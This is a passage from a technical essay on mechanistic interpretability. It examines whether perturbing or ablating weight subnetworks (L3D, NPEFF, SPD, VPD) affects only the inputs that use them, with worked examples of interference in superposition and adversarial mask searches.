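Curvature can help by making the change on the relevant input grow faster or by partly cancelling the slope on another input. But an intervention usually has few relevant inputs and many others, and each of the others adds a chance that curvature will increase an unwanted change.

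Chrisman and colleagues concluded from the squaring experiment that the gradients at the original weights are a relatively good guide to what happens further away. Moderate perturbations could easily have disturbed everything even if the gradients were specific, but this didn't happen over the distances they tried.

### Can gradients be trusted in larger networks?

Chrisman and colleagues give two reasons to think that this extends beyond toy networks. The first is that researchers have used attribution patching to find activations that affect a model's output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if some of the model's activations on one input were replaced by those from another. The second is that adding a steering vector, the difference between a model's activations on paired inputs, to the model's activations can push it towards a chosen behaviour.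 This can work even when the added vector is larger than the original difference.

Both techniques involve changes to activations, so they are indirect evidence about changes to weights. Two of the three people behind L3D also became more sceptical about gradients. In their paper on stochastic decomposition, published two months later, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that gradient-based attributions are "often poor approximations of ground-truth causal importance" and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. Both this paper and the L3D paper cite work by Syed and colleagues as evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced gradients with a learned estimate of causal importance, which they trained by ablating many subcomponents at once by random amounts.

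The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the later criticism was aimed at an earlier decomposition method that used gradients to decide which parts of a network each input needed. That method predicts the effect of removing a whole part, which may be a large change, from the effect of a tiny change. L3D uses gradients to find the directions. It found the right ones in the toy networks, so gradients seem good enough for that purpose there. It is harder to predict how far someone can move along a direction before the network's outputs on other inputs change, and the only way to be sure is to make the perturbation and measure its effects.

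Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large networks are overparameterised, having many more weights than their task requires. Such networks may have wider regions of weight space in which the loss stays low, or more directions in which the weights can move without consequence. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction would then be less likely to interfere with computations that other inputs use. They didn't test this conjecture, for example by using progressively smaller networks to square the same five numbers.

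The squaring network is consistent with the conjecture, but it has so much room to spare that it isn't a demanding test. A pair of GELU neurons is enough to approximate a square, because

$$\text{GELU}(z) + \text{GELU}(-z) \approx 0.8\,z^2$$

for small $z$. A pair can also pass a number on unchanged, since $\text{GELU}(z) - \text{GELU}(-z) = z$. So ten neurons per layer are enough to give each of the five inputs its own pair of neurons all the way through the network, with no weights shared between computations. Chrisman and colleagues list this network among those with superposition, on the grounds that sparse inputs encourage it. But the network didn't need superposition, and if training happened to keep the five computations apart, the specific effects would be unsurprising.

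The five-feature network, by contrast, has to fit five features into two hidden dimensions. Chrisman and colleagues point out that its computations still don't share weights. Each weight connects one feature to one hidden dimension, so it belongs only to that feature's subnetwork.

### An earlier test on language and image classifiers

Before Chrisman's group, Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, perturbed weights along learned directions and compared the effects on different inputs. They used much larger networks and reported ratios.

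Their method starts from the Fisher information matrix $F(x)$, which describes how sensitive a network's predictions on input $x$ are to small changes in its weights. For a small step of length $\delta$ in direction $v$,

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\, v^\top F(x)\, v.$$

The KL divergence from the original predictions has no term proportional to $\delta$, because it is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$. L3D avoids this zero gradient by using a reference output, whereas Matena and Raffel worked with the second-order term directly.

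They assumed that each input uses only a few of the network's computations, and that a given computation uses much the same weights on every input. On this assumption, one can approximate every input's matrix as a sum of shared components,

$$F(x_i) \approx \sum_j a_{ij}\, g_j g_j^\top,$$

where $g_j$ is a direction in parameter space and the coefficient $a_{ij} \geq 0$ measures how much component $j$ contributes on input $i$. Inputs with high coefficients for the same component often had something recognisable in common. One component belonged to a model that decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its top examples were pairs in which the second sentence added a detail that the first had left open, such as what was cooking in a pot.

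To perturb one component and leave the others alone, Matena and Raffel took its direction $g_j$ and removed the parts that lay along other components' directions. They made an exception for components whose directions had a cosine of 0.35 or more with $g_j$, since removing those would have taken away much of $g_j$. They moved the weights a distance of 0.1, then divided the mean KL divergence on the component's top 128 examples by the mean on 10,000 random examples.

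For the sentence model, a version of the language model BERT, the median ratio across components was 7.64. For an image classifier, ResNet-50, the median was 4.81 with a variant of the method that keeps only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix. Swapping the two variants between the models lowered the medians to 5.26 for the sentence model and 2.45 for the image classifier.

Matena and Raffel also checked for a confounder that could mislead any test of this kind. Predictions on some inputs are sensitive to almost every change in the weights. If a component's top examples were such inputs, the ratio would be high even for an unrelated direction. The size of an input's Fisher matrix measures this general sensitivity, so they computed the ratio of these sizes between the same two groups. The KL ratios tended to be significantly higher than the Fisher ratios, so general sensitivity doesn't account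 for most of the effect. Chrisman and colleagues report no such control, although it is less necessary in a toy network because we know which features are present.

The effects are therefore real but weakly specific. A KL ratio of 7.64 corresponds to only about a 2.8-fold difference in logits. The procedure also slightly favored high ratios, because for the language models it tried moving both along $g_j$ and against it and reported the higher ratio. According to the formula above, both directions should give the same KL divergence, but Matena and Raffel acknowledge, in describing the diagonal variant, that such equalities can break down because real perturbations aren't infinitesimal.

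Other choices may have lowered the ratios. For the sentence model, they saved memory by keeping only 65,536 of the roughly 330 million numbers that describe each input's Fisher matrix, and they call the resulting approximations "not particular[ly] close". Closer approximations might yield more specific directions.

The top examples in these tests were chosen by their coefficients, which come from the same local sensitivities that the perturbation uses. This is less circular than choosing the inputs that changed most, because the prediction was made before the weights were moved and could have failed at a distance of 0.1. But the test can't show that the components correspond to computations the network performs.

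Matena and Raffel studied that question using a transformer whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program, a much simplified version of the sentence task. With 32 components, 30 each had top examples that all shared some concept used in the program. With 128 components, 92 did. This is good evidence that the method can group inputs by the computations they use. However, the ratios come from the classifiers, whose true computations nobody knows.

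They also tried to use the perturbations to correct the sentence model's errors. They picked 48 components whose top examples included many of the model's wrong answers and moved the weights a distance of 0.3 along each. Only four of these perturbations raised the model's accuracy by at least 0.5%. They describe this as mostly a proof of concept.

### Where the perturbation results stop

Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to parts of two existing networks, but report no interventions on either. They split an attention block of the small language model trained on children's stories (the TinyStories dataset) into 100 subnetworks, with a reconstruction error of 40%. For a block of MobileNet, an image classifier, the error was 23%, and 40% of the subnetworks were "dead", meaning that the top-10% selection no longer picked them for any input. It is therefore still unknown whether perturbing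 the "Once upon" subnetwork would change the model's output on other texts.

More surprisingly, they report no interventions on the two toy networks in which computations have to share weights. In one, ten inputs pass through five hidden dimensions, and each of the ten outputs is a different weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights leading to output 1 therefore take part in the computations for all ten inputs. L3D found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4%, and the coefficients they recovered from the subnetworks correlated strongly with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). The other network has 30 inputs in groups of five that are always present or absent together, and L3D found subnetworks that matched the groups.

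So L3D can identify subnetworks that share weights, but it may not be possible to change them separately. Suppose two subnetworks have directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ with a cosine of 0.3. Moving the weights a distance $\delta$ along $v_1$ also moves them $0.3\,\delta$ along $v_2$. If the outputs on some inputs depend only on $v_2$, and are as sensitive to it as the outputs on the relevant inputs are to $v_1$, they change 30% as much. The ratio of intended to off-target change is then about 3.3. Making $\delta$ smaller doesn't improve this ratio, although it does reduce the off-target effects of curvature relative to the intended change.

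One remedy is to remove the overlap first, much as Matena and Raffel did, by moving along $v_1 - 0.3\,v_2$. To first order, inputs that depend only on $v_2$ don't change, and inputs that depend on $v_1$ keep 91% of the effect. That loss is worth accepting with two subnetworks, but if hundreds of subnetworks overlap with $v_1$, removing every overlap could leave very little of $v_1$ to move along. The network with ten inputs would have been convenient for measuring how quickly the loss grows with the number of subnetworks, since the right answer for each subnetwork is already known.

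## How does interference between feature embeddings spread an intervention to other inputs?

Overlap between feature embeddings caused the slight off-target effects that Chrisman and colleagues saw in the five-feature network. We can work out the effect by hand in an idealised version of that network.

### A pentagon on paper

The weights in this example are an illustration, not the weights of any published network. Five features share two hidden dimensions. Their embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_5$ have length 1 and point in directions 72 degrees apart, so the inner product of two neighbouring embeddings is 0.309, and that of two embeddings further apart is −0.809. The hidden activations are $h = \sum_i x_i e_i$, and output $j$ is

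$$\text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h - 0.309).$$

Each embedding appears twice in the weights, once in the encoder column that writes the feature into the hidden layer and once in the decoder row that reads it out.

In input 1, only feature 1 is present, with value 1. Output 1 is then 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The neighbouring outputs, 2 and 5, are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0. For outputs 3 and 4 the sum is −1.118, which the ReLU turns into 0. Elhage and colleagues describe both effects in their trained networks: negative interference causes no error when only one feature is present, because the ReLU removes it, and a negative bias can cancel small positive interference. In their networks, training also made the embeddings slightly longer, which compensated for the bias. The embeddings here stay at length 1, so output 1 is 0.691 instead of 1.

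Now multiply feature 1's encoder column and decoder row by a number $k$.

| $k$ | Output 1 on input 1 | Output 1 on inputs 2 and 5 | Output 1 on inputs 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.691 | 0.309 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0.5 |

Setting the weights to zero removes the computation and changes nothing on the other four inputs. Doubling them raises output 1 by 3.0 on input 1, but also by 0.309 on the two neighbouring inputs.

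The asymmetry comes from the bias and the ReLU. On inputs 2 and 5, the sum arriving at output 1 is exactly 0 before the intervention. Shrinking feature 1's weights makes the sum negative, which the ReLU sets to 0, while enlarging them makes it positive. On inputs 3 and 4, the sum starts at −1.118 and enlarging the weights lowers it further, so the output stays at 0.

The intended change also grows faster than the unwanted one. Feature 1's signal passes through both sets of altered weights, so it scales with $k^2$, whereas a neighbour's signal passes through only one set. The ratio of the intended change to the unwanted one is 9.7 at $k = 2$ and would be higher at $k = 3$, so a larger perturbation isn't always less specific.

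In the last row of the table, the signs of both lists of weights are reversed, so output 1 looks normal again on input 1. But output 1 is now 0.5 on inputs 3 and 4, where it should be 0, because reversing the sign of −0.809 makes harmless interference harmful.

Ablation is perfectly specific here only because the bias exactly cancels the neighbours' interference. With a bias of −0.1, output 1 would be 0.209 on input 2 before ablation, when it should be 0 because feature 1 is absent. Ablating feature 1 would correct this error, but a measure of change from the original output would still count the correction as an off-target effect.

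### Deleting a direction from the activations

Researchers often intervene on activations instead of weights. To remove feature 1 this way, one can subtract everything in the hidden activations that lies along its embedding:

$$h' = h - (e_1 \cdot h)\, e_1.$$

On input 1 this has the same effect as ablating the weights, and output 1 falls to 0. But on input 3 the hidden vector is $e_3$, which has a component of −0.809 along $e_1$ even though feature 1 is absent. The subtraction removes that component too, and output 3 falls from 0.691 to

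$$1 - 0.809^2 - 0.309 \approx 0.036.$$

When the network is given feature 3, output 2 rises from 0 to 0.25 after the intervention. The effect on input 2 is smaller, with output 2 falling from 0.691 to 0.595 and output 3 rising to 0.25. This happens because removing one of the two dimensions leaves a line on which features 2 and 3 point the same way.

The weight ablation doesn't spread to the other inputs because the encoder column multiplies $x_1$, which is 0 on those inputs. The deletion removes everything along $e_1$, including what other features contribute.

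Changes to weights are not always more specific than changes to activations. Subtracting from every encoder column its component along $e_1$ changes only weights, but produces exactly the same deletion. An activation-level intervention can also be made more selective by first estimating how strongly feature 1 is present and then subtracting only that much. If the estimate uses the network's own threshold, it is 0 on inputs 2 to 5, so the intervention has no effect on those inputs.

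The weight ablation has an advantage because the encoder receives the five features separately, whereas a weight matrix in the middle of a deep network usually doesn't. If a rank-one piece of such a matrix reads along $e_1$, it gets −0.809 on input 3, as the deletion did. Whether ablating the piece changes the output on input 3 then depends on what later layers do with that −0.809.

### Two features at once

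So far, each input has contained one feature. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present with value 1. Their embeddings reinforce each other, and both outputs are 1.0. Ablating feature 1's weights reduces output 1 to 0, as intended, but also reduces output 2 to 0.691.

If features 1 and 3 are present instead, their embeddings add up to a vector pointing along $e_2$. Outputs 1 and 3 are then both 0 and output 2 is 0.309, so the network gets this input completely wrong. Ablating feature 1 changes only the outputs for other features. Output 1 stays at 0, while output 3 rises from 0 to 0.691 and output 2 falls to 0.

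A test that sorts changes by input would count all of these changes as on-target, because the input contains feature 1. Sorting by output would detect them. In the toy experiments, if each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, 19% of the inputs that contain feature 1 also contain at least one other feature. If each is present half the time, 94% do.

### Width and sparsity

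Two dimensions are an extreme case. In a layer with $n$ dimensions, two random directions have an inner product of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.03 for $n = 1{,}024$. If $s$ other features are present with value 1, their contributions along a given embedding partly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{s/n}.$$

With 100 features present in 1,024 dimensions, the interference is 0.31, about the same as the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon. A wide layer therefore doesn't guarantee low interference if many features are present at once.

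Widening the layer also doesn't reduce the total interference if the number of features grows in proportion. For $m$ evenly spread embeddings of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squared inner products of one embedding with all the others sum to $m/n - 1$. In the pentagon this is 5/2 − 1 = 1.5. Elhage's group express the same fact by assigning each feature a fraction of a dimension, here two fifths. With 500 features in 200 dimensions the total is still 1.5, but it is spread over 499 other features, so a typical overlap is only 0.055.

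Spreading interference across many features helps because a threshold can remove many small overlaps more easily than a few large ones. Suppose the 500-feature network has a bias of −0.2 and someone doubles feature 1's weights. On an input with one other feature, output 1 changes only if that feature's overlap with feature 1 exceeds 0.1. If the overlaps are roughly normally distributed, about 3% of the other features meet this condition, compared with half in the pentagon. But when ten other features are present at value 1, their overlaps with feature 1 typically sum to about 0.17 in magnitude, and output 1 changes on about 28% of inputs.

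These estimates treat the embeddings as random or evenly spread, but training may arrange them differently. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features that never appeared together. Overlaps between features from different sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because the network never has to read features from both sets on the same input. An intervention's side effects could therefore appear on inputs unrelated to its target.

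### Why nobody can delete just the interference

To study how interference might be removed without changing the useful connections, Olah and colleagues multiply the decoder and encoder together. This gives one *virtual weight* for the effect of each input feature on each output. In the pentagon, the virtual weights form a 5 × 5 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.309 or −0.809 everywhere else. The diagonal entries are the useful connections, from each feature to its own output, and the rest are *interference weights*.

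One note, described as very preliminary, defines interference weights in two ways. The first definition is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight that an ideal network without superposition would have. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it wouldn't increase the loss. Size isn't a reliable guide to interference under either definition. In an experiment that put 128 features into 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

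The network doesn't store virtual weights as separate numbers. The pentagon's 25 virtual weights come from a two-dimensional hidden layer, so their matrix has rank 2. Changing any single entry would raise the rank to 3, which no encoder and decoder with two hidden dimensions can produce. The change to feature 1's weights above multiplied eight interference weights by $k$ and the useful one by $k^2$.

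Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer whose roughly 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. On the direct path from input token to predicted token, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths lower the probability of "utions", so this weight usually has little effect.

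When Turner's group removed the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). So most of these connections make little difference in the unedited model, but they may not stay harmless after an edit. If an intervention weakened the paths that suppress "utions", or enlarged the embedding of "IN", the connection might start to matter, much as the neighbours in the pentagon did at $k = 2$. Turner's group didn't test this. They point out that no edit to the original parameters corresponds to removing one virtual weight, and they expect similar interference in parameter decompositions.

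### Computing with overlapping features

If a network computes with features in superposition rather than only storing them, its computations may also have to share weights. Chrisman and colleagues call this *circuit superposition*. They think real networks are very unlikely to avoid it, because only a limited number of subnetworks can have mutually orthogonal directions in parameter space.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove results about how much computation can fit. Each of their features is either present (1) or absent (0), and at most a few are present at once. A layer with activations $a(x)$ represents feature $f_k$ with interference $\varepsilon$ if there is some direction $r_k$ such that, on every input,

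$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

This gives a simple guarantee about ablation. Suppose the next weight matrix contains a rank-one piece that reads along $r_k$ and writes a vector $u$. If feature $k$ is present, the reading is at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and if it is absent, the reading is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. Removing the piece therefore changes that matrix's output at least

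$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

times as much on inputs with the feature as on inputs without it. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the ratio is 19. In their constructions $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the guaranteed ratio grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$.

The guarantee applies only if the network contains such a piece. Hänni and colleagues also prove that wide layers with *random* weights represent the logical AND of every pair of their input features in this sense. A feature can therefore be readable from a layer even if no later computation uses it, and a subnetwork built around such a feature would have no relevant inputs.

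Their main example is a network that deliberately computes the AND of every pair of features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, which for a million features means about 500 billion neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead reads from a random subset of the features and turns on if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that read from both features 1 and 2 shows whether both are present. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons for $m$ features, even if the inputs are already in superposition.

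Each neuron in this construction serves more than one pair of features, so deleting the neurons for one pair also damages the computations for other pairs, especially those that share a feature with it. Let $p$ be the probability that a given neuron reads from a given feature, and suppose we delete every neuron that reads from both features 1 and 2. This removes a share $p$ of the neurons for features 1 and 3, because that share also reads from feature 2. For features 3 and 4, the share is $p^2$. If $p$ is 5%, the AND of features 1 and 3 loses about 5% of its neurons, while the AND of features 3 and 4 loses 0.25%.

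This example depends on having as many as a million features. In the simplest version of the proof, where the inputs aren't in superposition, $p$ is $(\ln m)^2/\sqrt{n}$ for $m$ features and $n$ neurons. With a million features, $p$ falls to 5% at about 15 million neurons, far fewer than one per pair. With only 1,000 features, it would take about 900,000 neurons to reach 5%, more than the 499,500 needed for one per pair. The results are asymptotic, and a trained network might well be more efficient than a construction chosen to make a proof work.

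The small errors can grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which takes features with interference $\varepsilon$ and returns the same features with much less interference. A network of width $n$ can then emulate a many-layer logical circuit of width about $n^{1.5}$.

Error correction would make many interventions look more specific, because it would erase small off-target changes before they reached the output. But it could also erase a small perturbation's intended effect. If a perturbation lowers a relevant feature from 1 to 0.95, the next correction layer may restore it to 1. A small perturbation might then leave the output unchanged on every input, while a larger one might suddenly have a strong effect. Hänni and colleagues cite follow-up work which found that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations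 barely change its output. They call this weak evidence for error correction.

### Whole circuits in one network

Researchers had combined networks on purpose before anyone proposed this theory. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many models in one set of parameters and retrieved each one individually. They could train one of the models for thousands of steps without significantly interfering with the others.

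*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the theory from logic gates to small neural networks. It concluded that the number of small networks that fit inside a large one depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong because errors grew too much from layer to layer, but the August 2025 correction to the post keeps the main conclusions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) gives a construction that fixes the problem.

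They embed $T$ small circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer, in a network with $D$ neurons per layer. There are more circuit neurons than network neurons, so they have to share. Each circuit neuron gets copies on several network neurons, chosen so that any two neurons from different circuits have at most one network neuron in common. At most $z$ circuits are active on any input. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the largest number of circuits that fit is about

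$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}.$$

This is far below the number of features that a layer can merely store, which grows exponentially with $D$. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove limits that no construction can exceed.

The main source of error is noise that passes through inactive circuits. An inactive circuit's activations are 0, but its weights are still in the network. Active circuits leak a signal of typical size $\sqrt{zd/D}$ into each inactive one. In the next layer, the inactive circuit's weights process that signal, and some of it leaks back into the active circuits. With $T$ circuits, this noise is typically about $\sqrt{zT}\,d/D$ in an active circuit from the second layer onward, and it slowly accumulates.

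From these formulas we can estimate what ablating one circuit would do. Take a network with 8,000 neurons per layer that contains 8,000 circuits of four neurons each, with five active at a time. (The formulas leave out constant factors, so these are rough figures, in units where an active circuit's signal is 1.)

| What changes when someone ablates one circuit | Typical size |
|---|---|
| The circuit's own signal, on inputs where it is active | 1 |
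| Another active circuit, on the same inputs | 0.02 |
| An active circuit, on inputs where the ablated one is inactive | 0.001 |
| For comparison: noise already in an active circuit | 0.1 |

On inputs that don't use the circuit, removing it takes away noise equal to about a thousandth of the signal in other circuits. A single ablation in such a network would therefore be very specific, but this conclusion doesn't extend to removing thousands of circuits together.

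Individual overlaps also vary around the typical sizes. If each circuit neuron has ten copies, about 95% of pairs of circuit neurons in corresponding positions share no network neuron. The other 5% share one, so their overlap is 0.1 rather than 0.02. Ablating a circuit would therefore barely affect most of the other circuits active at the same time, but would noticeably affect a few.

This analysis depends on strong assumptions. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that inactive circuits filter out small amounts of noise, but they don't show how a network would learn to do this. They also assume that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. If two circuits do similar things, their errors can add up instead of partly cancelling, so an intervention on one circuit may affect similar ones much more than the formulas predict.

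*Rotations in Superposition* provides some experimental support. It describes a network with hand-coded weights that rotates two-dimensional inputs, with many rotations in superposition. A comment on the post reports that the theory works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. In the example above, this quantity is 0.002. But to stay below 0.004 while holding twice as many circuit neurons as it has neurons, a network would need layers more than 500 times as wide as the circuits. The comment adds that networks small enough for a laptop have little room for superposition.

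It is less clear whether training produces anything like this construction. Linsefors expects each circuit to use only a small share of the network's neurons, since any neuron that passes on a signal also passes on noise. In her preliminary experiments, toy networks with one computing layer didn't learn such sparse connections, but they did once she added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from earlier layers. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy network for the AND problem. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes that one earlier toy model computes in superposition.

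The perturbation experiments by Chrisman's group don't settle this either, because the largest errors in the theory first appear in the second computing layer, and the five-feature network has only one such layer. The squaring network has more layers, but its computations don't need to share weights.

### When shared weights don't add up

In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, the network's weights are the sum of the weights for each circuit, so you can subtract one circuit and leave the others in place. Most parameter decomposition methods rely on the same assumption, but Olah and colleagues have come to doubt that it always holds.

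In one example, a network must multiply each of two features by 2, using a hidden layer with a single dimension. The network can give the features opposite embeddings, 1 and −1, and multiply the hidden activation by 2. One ReLU then reads out the positive values and another reads out the negative ones. The two computations share this weight of 2 instead of each adding 2 to it, so subtracting the 2 that the first computation needs leaves a weight of 0 and removes the second computation too.

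A defender of parameter decomposition could reply that this is one subnetwork, "multiply by 2", and that inputs with either feature use it, so ablating it would be perfectly specific. This reply works here because the two computations share the whole weight. Olah and colleagues argue that it becomes less natural when embeddings are not exact opposites, because the computations then share only part of their weights and need different values. There may then be no way to divide the weights into subnetworks so that removing one computation leaves the other intact.

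## Does specificity survive when many subnetworks are removed together?

Saying that a language model closes a bracket using 200 pieces of its weights implies that it could still do so with the thousands of other pieces removed at once. Tests that ablate one piece at a time can't establish this. If a network stores a fact twice and either copy is enough, removing one copy changes nothing, but removing both loses the fact. Conversely, if two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same output, removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, but removing both changes nothing.

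### Every combination at once

Ablation-based parameter decomposition therefore sets a stricter requirement. It multiplies each piece $c$ by a *mask* $m_c$. A mask of 1 leaves the piece in place and a mask of 0 removes it. The allowed masks depend on the piece's causal importance $g_c(x)$ for the input $x$:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

If the importance is 1, the mask has to be 1. If it is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if it is 0.2, the mask can't fall below 0.2. In their 2025 paper on stochastic decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay approximately the same for *every* choice of the numbers $r_c$. For a network with a single weight matrix, this means

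$$f\Big(x,\ \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top\Big) \approx f(x, W) \quad \text{for all } r.$$

Ablating one unneeded piece is the special case in which $r_c$ is 0 for that piece and 1 for all the others. A decomposition that meets the requirement therefore satisfies the "little effect on others" half of the specificity hypothesis for every piece. But the requirement also covers removing many unneeded pieces together, and single ablations are a tiny fraction of those cases. The language model from the 2026 paper needs only about 205 of its 9,972 working pieces at a given token, which leaves about 9,767 single ablations to check and about $10^{2940}$ ways to remove some of the unneeded pieces completely and keep the rest.

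Partial ablations count as well, because partly removing a piece can change the output even when removing all of it doesn't. Suppose a piece adds 1 to a number $h$, which is otherwise 0, and a later layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h - 0.5)$. The result is 0 whether the piece is intact or completely removed, but 0.5 when the piece's contribution is halved.

The formula doesn't cover the other half of the hypothesis, that ablating a piece strongly affects the inputs that need it. Setting every importance to 1 would satisfy the formula trivially, because nothing could then be removed. The methods prevent this by penalising high importance values. Even so, a piece with an importance of 1 may have no effect when ablated alone. In the example of the fact stored twice, removing both copies loses the fact, so one copy must have an importance of 1, even though removing only that copy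 changes nothing.

### What the requirement rules out

The lookup-table trick invents weights for every training input. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 2 and has three training inputs. Someone could split the weight into pieces of 2, 2, 2 and −4, which add up to 2. They could then claim that input 1 needs only the first piece, input 2 only the second, input 3 only the third, and that no input needs the −4.

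In a network with a single weight of 2 that all three inputs use, the weight can be split into pieces of 2, 2, 2 and −4, with each input supposedly needing only one of the 2s. Removing all the other pieces leaves a weight of 2, so every input gets exactly the right output. But if a second 2 also stays in, the weight becomes 4, and if the −4 stays in instead, it becomes −2. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues include a leftover piece like the −4 so that the pieces add up to the original weights.

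Single ablations can expose this trick, because removing the second piece on input 1 leaves a weight of 0. But they would miss a subtler failure. Suppose 9,767 pieces each add 0.001 to the logit of the correct word, and the decomposition labels all of them unneeded. Removing any one of them has a negligible effect, but removing them all lowers the logit by almost 10, so the pieces labeled unneeded would together do a large part of the computation.

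### Random masks

Nobody can try $10^{2940}$ combinations, so Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the 2025 method, samples them. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Estimate the importance $g_c$ of every piece on the current input.
2. Draw each mask at random, uniformly between $g_c$ and 1.
3. Run the network with the masked weights and measure how far its output is from the original output.
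4. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce this distance, the total importance $\sum_c |g_c|^p$ (for some power $p > 0$), and the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks whose computations they knew, and found that one random draw per step was enough. In networks that squeeze five features into two dimensions or forty into ten, SPD found one piece per feature, and each piece pointed in the same direction as the true weights to three decimal places. In a network that uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, SPD split the input weights into 100 pieces, one per function, even though the functions share neurons.

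SPD estimates each piece's importance with a separate, very small network, whose only input is the amount of the incoming activation along the piece's read direction. The 2026 method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), uses one large transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, at every token in the text. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

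An importance network that large could learn a lot about language by itself, which would be a problem if it could encode the answers in the masks. Bushnaq's group found that when they trained a decomposition using the importance values directly as masks, almost perfect reconstruction was trivial and didn't show that the pieces captured the model's computation. Random masks make it much harder to encode answers this way, because the importance network sets only a lower limit for each mask and can't control the random value above it.

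Random masks also have a weakness, because the average of 9,767 independent draws from 0 to 1 is almost always within 0.01 of 0.5. If every matrix is masked this way, each set of masks removes close to half of the unneeded weights, so training almost never includes a network that has lost nearly all of them or a lopsided selection of them. VPD adds some variety by masking a random selection of the matrices at each step, but the draws within each masked matrix still average about 0.5.

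### Masks chosen to do damage

VPD adds a search for harmful masks. The search computes how the KL divergence from the original output changes with each $r_c$, moves every $r_c$ in the direction that increases the divergence, clips each to between 0 and 1, and repeats. During training, it makes three of these updates for each update of the pieces. For evaluation, it starts over and makes many more updates.

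In a control run that left out this search but was otherwise trained identically, the decomposition was worse, especially when the $r_c$ were small and most of the unneeded weights were therefore gone. Random masks hardly ever reach this region.

The decomposed model has four layers and was trained on a large collection of mostly English text and code. Its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual next token, is 2.71. For each masked version, Bushnaq and colleagues also report how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

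| Masks | Cross-entropy | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with importance 0 removed | 2.94 | 12% |

Partly removing thousands of pieces at random leaves a language model that works but is noticeably weaker. Under these random masks, the loss rises by 0.13, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 12%. The original model had already reached this higher loss 27% of the way through training. Late training improves the loss very slowly, so small differences represent a lot of learning. Removing all the unneeded pieces raises the loss more, even though the remaining pieces are supposed to account for everything the model does.

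The search for harmful masks produced much larger changes. Bushnaq's group ran it on 128 texts of 512 tokens each:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Text generated under the masks from a 20-step search was still "not *entirely* nonsensical", in the paper's words. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of about 8 from the original, so the masked model becomes worse than this uniform guess somewhere between 80 and 160 steps. A divergence of 25.3 would result if the original model were certain of a token and the masked model gave that token a probability of one in a hundred billion.

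All of this damage comes from weights that the decomposition marks as unneeded. The true worst case may be even more damaging, because the divergence was still rising at 320 steps and Bushnaq and colleagues describe their search procedure as relatively primitive.

### How harmless pieces do harm together

Interference offers an explanation even if every piece is labelled correctly. In the theory of circuits in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise to the active ones. Suppose a network has several thousand idle circuits, and each adds 0.032 or −0.032 to some output, with either sign equally likely. (As before, 0.032 is the typical overlap in a layer with about 1,000 dimensions.) Removing one idle circuit shifts the output by 0.032, which is negligible if the signal has size 1.

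Removing 100 circuits at random shifts the output by about $0.032 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.32$, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. If the 100 removed circuits all contribute with the same sign, nothing cancels and the output shifts by $0.032 \times 100 = 3.2$, which is enough for the noise to exceed the signal.

In general, removing $k$ idle circuits that each contribute noise of size $\varepsilon$ gives

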